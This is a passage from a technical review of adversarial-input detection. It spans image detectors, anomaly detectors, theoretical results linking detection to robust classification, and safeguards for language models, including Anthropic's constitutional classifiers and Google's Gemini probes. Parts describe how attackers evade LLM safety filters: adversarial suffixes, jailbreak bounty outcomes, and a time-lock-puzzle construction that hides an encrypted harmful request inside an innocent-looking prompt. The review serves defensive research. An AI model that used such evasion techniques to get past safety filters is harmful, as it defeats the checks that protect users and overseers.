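Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares five detectors trained on two gradient-based attacks and tested on four others. On one unfamiliar attack, the detectors caught between 45% and 100% of attacked images. Even these rates overstate how well some of the detectors work. One that caught 69% of attacked images was right on only 49.5% of all images, so it apparently flagged clean images about as often as attacked ones.

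Other detectors transfer well to attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong performance on four kinds of attack after training on PGD alone. VoteAlign, also trained on PGD, caught between 99.48% and 100% of attacks from five different methods. But all five methods searched the same set of images, those within 3/255 of the original in every colour value. The result therefore shows that VoteAlign does not depend on one search method, but not whether it can recognise a new kind of change.

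A developer can train a detector on many attacks at once, but good results on those attacks do not show how well it handles unfamiliar ones, as *NeuroTrace* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiments. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also warns that an unbalanced mix of attacks may make a text detector better at catching frequent attacks but worse at catching rare ones, which an attacker can then choose. Density detectors and others that train only on natural inputs avoid this problem. They depend instead on attacks looking unusual, and the density scores on CIFAR-10 show how that can fail.

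### Adversarially trained detectors

Developers can also train the detector against attacks that adapt to it, as adversarial training does for classifiers. Metzen and colleagues did this in their original paper. An attack on both the classifier and their ordinary detector, with changes of only 1/255 per colour value, reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance and the classifier's to below 30%. They then trained a detector on fresh attacks against its current version, varying how much each attack focused on fooling the classifier or the detector. This detector stayed above 70% accuracy whatever balance the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner seem not to have tested this version, since they describe a detector trained on a fixed set of attacked images.

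Anomaly detectors have a somewhat different task. They learn what normal inputs look like and flag everything else, such as a scratched part on a production line. An attacker can alter the picture of a scratched part so that it passes, or of a good part so that it sets off an alarm. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector called COBRA to resist both. Since the training data contain no anomalies, they had to make some:

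1. Distort a normal image heavily, for example by erasing or shuffling pieces of it, until a separate model no longer considers it normal.
2. Attack both the normal and the distorted images with small changes.
3. Train the network to place each image close to its attacked version and far from its distorted one.

The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a detector assigns a higher anomaly score to a random anomaly than to a random normal image. Guessing gives 50%, and a score near zero under attack means that the detector almost always ranks normal images as more anomalous than anomalies. Over ten datasets, COBRA, which uses adversarial training, averaged 84.1% without an attack and 65.8% under a 1,000-step PGD attack with perturbation limits of 2/255 or 4/255. Transformaly, a detector without adversarial training, fell from 88.1% to 4.1%. The best earlier detector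 with adversarial training reached 39.7% under attack.

The improvement is large, but 65.8% is not far above guessing, and it may be too high. On MNIST, COBRA scored 96.4% under attack and 92.8% without one. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so the worst case cannot be better than the result without an attack. Either the attack failed on MNIST or the table contains an error. COBRA's robustness also depends on how the artificial anomalies are made, so the developer still has to guess what real anomalies will look like. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced their distortions with an older method based on rotating the images, AUROC under attack on photographs of industrial products fell from 75.1% to 12.9%.

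Related detectors also perform poorly under attack. *FrameShield* (2025) adversarially trains a detector for unusual events in video. The detector's AUROC under attack was between 30% and 79%, depending on the test, although the attacker could change each value by only half the smallest step in an 8-bit file (0.5/255). In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the AUROC of detectors built on large pretrained vision models fell to between 21% and 34% at the much larger limit of 8/255.

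Two studies from 2026 show how much the gain from detection depends on the attacker's knowledge. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra et al., 2026) trained anomaly detectors for medical data on the patients with the most regular records, plus adversarial samples from those patients. The share of attacks caught rose by 16.2% when the attacker could not see inside the system, but by only 3.93% when the attacker could. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested classifiers of particle-physics data, which attacks fooled about 70% of the time. A detector reduced this to between 5% and 8%, a larger improvement than adversarial training gave. Those attacks came from other training runs and did not target the detector, so the comparison favours detection.

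In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give an adversarially trained detector a harder test. They keep the original classifier and train a copy, the verifier, to label attacked images correctly, using attacks designed to fool both networks at once. After training, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. They set a separate threshold for each label so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

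Against attackers who knew the verifier and could change each colour value by up to 8/255, the system caught 39% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, 42% on SVHN and 47% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Four older kinds of detector caught between 0% and 2.4% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly. Nearly all the improvement came from the adversarial training, since without it 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 got through. This is progress, but more than half of the attacks still get through. The false-positive rate is also high, so in the earlier example of a million inputs, the system would catch about 40 of the 100 attacks and raise 50,000 false alarms.

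The verifier had been trained only on changes with a limit per colour value. When the attacker instead had a limit of 3.0 on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the hit rate dropped to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, but was 62% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training attacks could reach a length of only about 1.74, so the new attack could make much larger changes. STL-10 images normally have 27,648 values, which raises the length that training attacks could reach to about 5.2, above the new attack's limit.

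## Whether detecting an attack is easier than answering correctly

Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, anyone can turn a detector that withstands changes of up to ε into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. Detecting attacks of limited size is therefore easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the change. Other theorems cover attackers who can send any input, defenders who examine many inputs together, and limits on how long each side can compute.

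### From a detector to a classifier and back

In Tramèr's proof, a detector succeeds on an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and never mislabels an altered version within distance ε, though it may abstain on one. The new classifier handles an input z, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.
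3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector succeeds on a photograph x of a ship for ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes each colour value by at most 4/255 to produce z. If the detector labels z, the label is "ship", because z is within 8/255 of x. If it abstains, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x and x is within 4/255 of z. The search may find a different accepted image first, but that image is at most 4/255 from z and therefore at most 8/255 from x, so its label must also be "ship". The classifier therefore fails at distance ε/2 only on photographs where the detector fails at distance ε.

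The search makes this classifier too slow to use, because about 10²⁹³¹ images lie within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, even counting only those that an 8-bit file can store. A faster search would work just as well if it found an accepted image, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In general, a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. Here the ordinary photographs correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits.

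Tramèr also proved the converse. The proof builds a detector from a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. The detector uses the classifier to label an input z, then searches within ε/2 of z for an input with a different label, and abstains if it finds one. If this detector accepted a wrong label for some z within ε of x, every input within ε/2 of z would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the right label, so the detector cannot accept a wrong label for any z within ε of x.

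A detector built using the converse also abstains on ordinary inputs if a small change could make the classifier get them wrong, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would become a detector for changes of up to 16/255, but it would correctly classify only about 75% of unaltered photographs instead of 93.6%.

Both proofs need a proper distance metric. The first assumes that two changes of size ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε, which isn't true for patches. If one small patch turns x into z and another patch, in a different corner, turns z into a third image, no single small patch turns x into the third image. The converse also needs a point halfway between two inputs. If distance is the number of changed words, two sentences that differ in one word have no sentence halfway between them.

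The definition of success also matters because it counts rejecting a clean input as an error. A detector that rejects 40% of ordinary photographs but is never fooled on the rest therefore has a robust accuracy of 60%, and the proof yields a classifier with only that accuracy. The 60% figure may greatly understate the detector's usefulness to a service that can easily ask for another photograph.

The construction builds the classifier from a trained detector, so it needs no extra examples. Limits that come from a shortage of data therefore apply to detectors as well. In the artificial problem of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows with ε². A detector at distance ε is at least as hard to learn as a classifier at ε/2, so the lower bound for detectors is a quarter of the one for classifiers and grows with dimension at the same rate. The trade-offs that Tramèr and Boneh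 proved between different kinds of attack carry over similarly. Results that show only that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not carry over, because the construction turns even a fast detector into a slow classifier.

### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. If the claims were correct, each detector would yield a classifier robust to changes half as large, and Tramèr could compare that classifier's accuracy with the best that adversarial training had achieved.

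Most detector papers did not report robust accuracy directly, so he estimated it from their error rates. A system's failure rate is at most the sum of its false-positive rate, missed-attack rate and ordinary error rate. For example, the reported rates for a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues were 20%, 19% and 5%, which imply that it succeeds on at least 56% of photographs. The table shows nine of the results.

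| Images | Change the detector claimed to withstand | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 per value | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Euclidean length 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Euclidean length 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
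| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per value | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per value | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 per value | 30% | 55% |

The detector reported to reach 75% at a length of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that length. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, though for two of them the margin was small (43% against 36%, and 7% against 5%). The MNIST claim at 8.9 cannot be true, because that length is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one with the other.

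None of the detector papers mentioned a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for in mathematical proofs: the method seems to give a much stronger result, which the paper never discusses. The likely explanation is weak testing. Most of the detector papers tested only fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks in the few others were probably too weak. Later attacks broke several of the detectors completely.

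The check cannot prove a claim false, because the implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time and the classifiers it is compared with had limited time. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data. Adversarially trained networks also fail on new images in ways that suggest a shortage of data rather than computation. This makes the claims implausible, which is enough for a sanity check.

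The same reasoning applies to VoteAlign, a newer detector that caught 99.97% of attacks within 3/255 and raised almost no false alarms. If that held against attackers who designed images to evade it, a slow search would turn it into a classifier that withstood changes of 1.5/255 and lost almost none of CLIP's ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained networks normally lose several percentage points of accuracy, so VoteAlign needs to be tested against such attackers before anyone relies on the result.

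Even so, a factor of two in perturbation size is useful. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 85% against perturbations of up to 2/255, 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255.

### Certified detectors

Certified detectors allow a cleaner comparison because their robust accuracy is proven and does not depend on how hard anyone tried to break them. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. According to Tramèr, the best certified classifier of the time reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector therefore covered changes twice as large with almost the same accuracy, as the theorems suggest. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing time would help certified classifiers by letting them check every image within the allowed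 change.

A certified classifier can also serve as a detector without the impractically long search. The system returns the classifier's label if it can prove that the label is constant within ε/2 of the input, and abstains otherwise. It will sometimes abstain even when the label is constant.

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes erase-and-check, a certified method for detecting harmful prompts. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. The method erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the method will reject the prompt whatever ending of up to 20 tokens the attacker adds.

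The guarantee holds only up to the chosen length, and the method requires far more computation if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere. With up to five inserted tokens in a prompt of 100, the filter must check about 79 million versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. The method gives no protection against a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise in its plain form, or that the attacker rewrites from scratch.

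*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates certified radii for a different kind of detector, a language model instructed to answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe". To limit false positives, the model is instructed to answer "Safe" when a request is unclear. The paper cautions that tests on a finite set of harmless prompts do not establish that the false-positive rate is zero.

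### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Results about distance don't apply to attackers who, like spammers, write their inputs from scratch. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for arbitrary inputs. The learner must be able to abstain, and it must see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on. It can then have both a low error rate on the test inputs and a low rejection rate on ordinary inputs.

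In their example, each input is a number, and the correct label is + inside some unknown interval and − outside it. Suppose the training examples include some labelled + and some labelled − on each side of them. The learner can then answer + between the lowest and highest + examples, answer − at or beyond the nearest − example on each side, and abstain in the two gaps between. The ends of the interval must lie in those gaps, so the learner is never wrong, whatever numbers an attacker sends.

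The problem is harder when all the training examples, say 10,000 of them, are −. The interval must lie in one of the gaps between neighbouring examples, but the learner cannot tell which. If it answers − everywhere, an attacker who knows the interval can make it wrong every time. If it abstains in every gap, it rejects nearly everything.

The learner can solve the problem if it receives the test inputs in a batch of 10,000. It abstains in any gap that contains more than 200 of them and answers − everywhere else. All its errors fall in the single gap that contains the interval, so it makes at most 200 errors, or 2% of the batch. It abstains in at most 49 of the roughly 10,000 gaps, because 50 gaps with more than 200 inputs each would exceed the batch. Even if the attacker fills the 49 gaps where ordinary inputs are most likely to fall, those gaps together contain only about 3% of ordinary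 inputs on average.

Lowering the limit from 200 to 100 would halve the errors but nearly double the rejections of ordinary inputs. More generally, if the learner allows an error rate of e, it may have to close about 1/e gaps, each containing about 1/n of the ordinary inputs. The error and rejection rates are roughly equal when e is about 1/√n.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to every class of predictors with a finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

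1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Receive the test batch, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of h.
3. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share e of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 3. Stop when there is no such classifier.

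The proof assumes that some function in the class is always right. That function agrees with h on the training examples, so Rejectron could find it in step 3. If h were wrong on more than a fraction e of the accepted test inputs, Rejectron would not have stopped. It rarely rejects ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and new ordinary inputs come from the same source. Each round rejects more than a fraction e of the batch, so there are at most 1/e rounds.

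With n training examples and n test inputs, both rates are at most about √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do fundamentally better. For linear classifiers of 28×28 images, their formula requires about 470 million training examples to bring both rates down to 1%, about a hundred times as many as Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound requires for robust learning within a perturbation set. The test batch has to be equally large. The guarantee is also much weaker if no classifier in the class is perfect. When the best one is wrong on 1% of inputs, the achievable rate can be on the order of √0.01, or 10%.

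No such limit applies to rejections of the test inputs themselves. In the example with 10,000 negative examples, all the test inputs might lie in a single gap. The learner would then be right to reject the entire batch, because it has no evidence about the labels in that gap. The theorem does guarantee that an attacker who alters part of a batch cannot cause many rejections among the rest. If the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the learner rejects at most those 30% plus a small share of the others.

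The batch is essential because, if a system decides where to abstain before seeing any test inputs, an attacker can find one input it gets wrong and send that input ten thousand times. In a batch, the repetition is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their method on handwritten letters, with an attacker who repeated the classifier's errors, and it rejected mostly the repeated letters. A platform that reviews uploaded images once a day could use such a method, but a chatbot that must answer each prompt immediately could use it only after answering.

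### Filters that are faster than the model

Companies usually want a prompt filter to use much less compute than the language model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that for some language models, no such filter can work. The proof applies to filters that can be trained by querying the model but have no access to its weights, and that must accept ordinary prompts.

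The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can create quickly but which takes a long time to solve. In the best-known design, the solver squares a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another.

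The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose its words. The attacker runs such a program but supplies this string instead, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
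3. The language model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. A filter that is much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

This theorem shows that such a language model exists, not that typical models behave this way. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden messages and obey them. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every model, but it is not evidence that a filter will fail for a particular one. A milder form of the problem is more plausible. A capable model might follow instructions in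 a cipher that a small filter cannot read.

Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key. In these versions, even a filter slower than the model fails, as long as its running time is polynomial. They proved a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, using a model and a definition of harm that they constructed. Under that definition, the harm in an answer depends on the solution of a puzzle hidden inside it. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting, as a good watermark does.

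They conclude that developers cannot make AI systems safe with filters outside the model, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. The first claim is too broad if it refers to all models. The proofs also do not rule out detectors that read a model's activations. In the construction, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before it can obey, so the request must appear somewhere in its internal computation.

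Filters do much better against known attacks on existing models. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), the better prompt filters caught roughly 70% to 100% of jailbreak prompts, including some from methods that succeed more than 90% of the time on models without a filter. But methods that work well on unfiltered models didn't need to evade a filter, so these rates may not hold against attackers who try to get past both the model and the filter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that some specific policies can be enforced exactly, but that perfect enforcement can't be guaranteed in general, even when the guard is itself a language model. It also argues that this limit does not make guardrails ineffective.

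### When attackers and defenders have limited computation

For some tasks, no efficient defender can either answer correctly or notice the attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give a simple example in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026). Each natural input contains a bit in plain view and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A classifier can always label natural inputs correctly by reading the plain bit. An attacker encrypts one random bit and writes an independent random bit in plain view. Without the key, no efficient defender can tell whether the two bits match, so any such defender is wrong about half the time and has no sign of the attack.

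Gluch and colleagues define a transferable attack as a single attack that fools every defender within a given limit on computation. Its opposite is a published model with a rule for flagging inputs, which together hold up against every attacker within such a limit. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the two, if the winning side can use roughly the square of the other side's computation. For example, a winner with circuits of a trillion logic gates would face opponents with circuits of about a million.

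The proof sets up a game in which the attacker chooses a program that produces inputs and the defender chooses one that labels and flags them. By a classical theorem, each side has a best random mixture of its programs. A mixture of relatively few programs is nearly as good, and a single, somewhat larger program can run it. If the attacker has the advantage in the game, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If the defender has the advantage, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and uses the defender's mixture to help flag inputs. The defender secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to use the mixture's own flags or to flag any input on which the mixture's label differs from the classifier's.

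The defence may be weaker than it sounds, because it only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs, and the difference can be tiny. For one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees a defence that either is wrong on fewer than 25% of an attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from that of natural inputs. Noticing such a difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs, so this kind of detection would rarely help a defender stop an individual attack.

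Generative tasks differ because one input can have many valid answers, so disagreement between two programs no longer shows that one is wrong. Gluch and colleagues used this to construct a task where computing after the input arrives beats any fixed published model with a comparable training budget. Each input is a stage of a very long calculation that nobody can shorten, with a proof that the stage is genuine. A valid answer to stage ℓ is any stage at least √ℓ steps later.

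Suppose the developer can compute a trillion steps during training. The attacker feeds the published model's answers back to it, and each valid answer moves the calculation forward. After about two million rounds, the model has to produce stages beyond those the developer could have calculated, and it fails. The attacker encrypts the stage where it fails and sends that as an input. Half of all natural inputs are also encrypted, so the flagging rule cannot distinguish the attack from them.

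A defender who can compute at that point can answer easily, because the input already contains an advanced stage of the calculation. The defender continues from there for about a million steps, using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. This is enough because an attacker with similar computing resources cannot reach a stage much beyond a trillion. At this ratio of resources, the task has neither a transferable attack nor a good published model, so the result for classification does not extend to it.

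The advantage depends on the published model having much less computation per answer than the active defender. If the published model could also run for a million steps, the defender could publish the whole procedure. The active defence also does its calculation without the trained model, so it does not directly describe a language model that reasons for longer, and the construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Still, it bears on the assumption behind Tramèr's check, that nobody knows how to gain robustness from computation alone. The construction provably achieves such a gain, though for a very different kind of task. Gluch and colleagues show that the same separation cannot occur for classification, because a developer can turn an active defence into a published one that flags disagreements.

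### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Another kind of defence rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that such a wrapper cannot have all of three properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe.

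In a simple case of the proof, each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that is also its harm score, and prompts scoring below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. Bhatt and colleagues proved this for any space of prompts that forms a single connected piece, and checked the proof with the program Lean.

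The failure may be harmless, because the prompt that gets through lies exactly on the threshold. If the threshold is strict enough, the model might respond to that prompt with a polite refusal. Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a stronger result, in which a region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through. This result requires the harm score to rise steeply at the threshold but change only slowly in the directions the wrapper moves prompts. A wrapper that moved prompts straight towards safety would not normally meet this condition.

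Their experiment illustrates how much the continuity condition matters. They scored 82 types of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found 66 to be unsafe. To meet the theorem's conditions, they designed a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of greatest improvement. The theorem predicted that three types would remain unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe. They also tried discontinuous wrappers, which the theorem does not cover and which could jump to a safer type of prompt nearby. As the allowed jump grew from one grid step to eight, the number of unsafe types fell from 55 to none.

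Real prompts consist of separate tokens, with nothing between one prompt and the next. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a continuous harm score can be fitted through any finite set of observations, and that the theorem then applies to the fitted score. But the threshold point may fall between real prompts, in which case no attacker can send it. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Merging prompts this way is hardly a defect, since the wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts.

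The trilemma does not apply to a detector that refuses prompts, because refusing does not rewrite the prompt and the change from answering to refusing is discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues mention classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study, but they also exclude discrete classifiers and systems that reject inputs. In the numerical example, a detector could allow every prompt with a harm score below 0.5 and refuse the rest, which would be both useful and completely safe. But it would have to compute each prompt's harm score, and no fast filter can do that for the language models that Ball and colleagues constructed.

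## Training and detection used together

Developers add detectors to adversarially trained models because neither defence stops every attack alone. Training reduces the number of attacks that work on the model, so the detector only has to catch the rest. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the same attacks defeat both defences, and on what happens to an attacker who gets caught.

### The arithmetic of two layers

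Suppose 5% of attacks beat the trained model and 5% escape the detector. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks do both, a twentyfold improvement on training alone. If the attacks that beat the model are exactly the ones that escape the detector, 5% still get through and the detector adds nothing. In general, the share that gets through is

P(beats the model) × P(escapes the detector, given that it beats the model)

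A developer needs to measure the second factor, and the detector's hit rate over all attacks can be a poor guide to it. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for inputs that defeat both. The layers may also share a weakness if both are language models. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) found that automated attacks could often sway language models that were grading other models' answers.

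Even 0.25% is not low enough if attempts are free. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. The detector becomes much more valuable if the first flag ends the attacker's access. Each attempt then beats both layers with probability 0.25%, gets flagged with probability 95%, or fails unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the first flag is

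0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

This assumes that the attacker cannot return under another identity, since someone with 1,000 accounts would again have a 93% chance of success. It also assumes that the attacker has to practise on the live system. Carlini and Wagner's attackers practised on their own copy of an image classifier, where nobody could flag them. Suspension also doesn't help if the same attacks defeat both layers. Every attempt then either succeeds or gets flagged, and the attacker's chance is 5%.

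Ending access at the first flag would also cut off ordinary users. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag. Waiting for five flags would reduce the share of such users who lose access to about 0.02%, while raising the attacker's chance of success only to about 1.3%. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a chemist whose ordinary questions resemble forbidden ones will set off the detector repeatedly.

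### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes detectors that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each kind, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Two classifiers learn from the results. One screens the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score gets too high.

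They measured what each layer added, using a random sample of prompts from people paid to attack a prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. The prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training probably had little effect because the prompts were written to get past it. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for real use.

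A later version was much more practical. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that beat the trained model, and this is the conditional rate to use in the layered calculation. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. The test set included some attacks designed to get past classifiers, but nobody had kept adapting them to this system.

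People adapted their attacks in a public trial in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants who had passed at least one of eight test questions held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on question after question. Participants could retry freely, an automatic grader showed them when they had succeeded, and the classifiers stayed the same throughout. A low success rate per attempt offers little protection under these conditions.

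Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, because each can look harmless on its own. Their final system adds a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
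3. The system averages the two scores, with nearly equal weights, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

This arrangement, called a cascade, saves a lot of computation, but it stops fewer attacks than two layers that can each block an attack alone, because an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the second classifier. Suppose the probe misses 2% of attacks and the classifier independently misses 5%. A cascade, which blocks an attack only if both flag it, would let 6.9% through, compared with 0.1% if either could block an attack alone. Developers can limit this loss by setting the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

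The table compares four versions. A "serious break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
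| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would still produce no more than one serious break about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The protected model and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers,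 using automated tools and substantial effort.

The experiments support choosing layers that fail in different ways. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did, and it used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which somewhat inflates every combination's results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

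Detection can also make a successful attack less useful, because disguising a request to evade it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on a difficult set of science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had got past the first classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They point out that this gap is worrying because a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

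### Google's probes

Google DeepMind developed probes for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary work because someone defending a network asks many of the same questions as someone attacking it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

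Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request buried in several hundred thousand tokens of computer code barely changes the average. That probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of these attacks, even though it was trained only on shorter prompts.

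The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, when instructed to judge the same prompts.

| Prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
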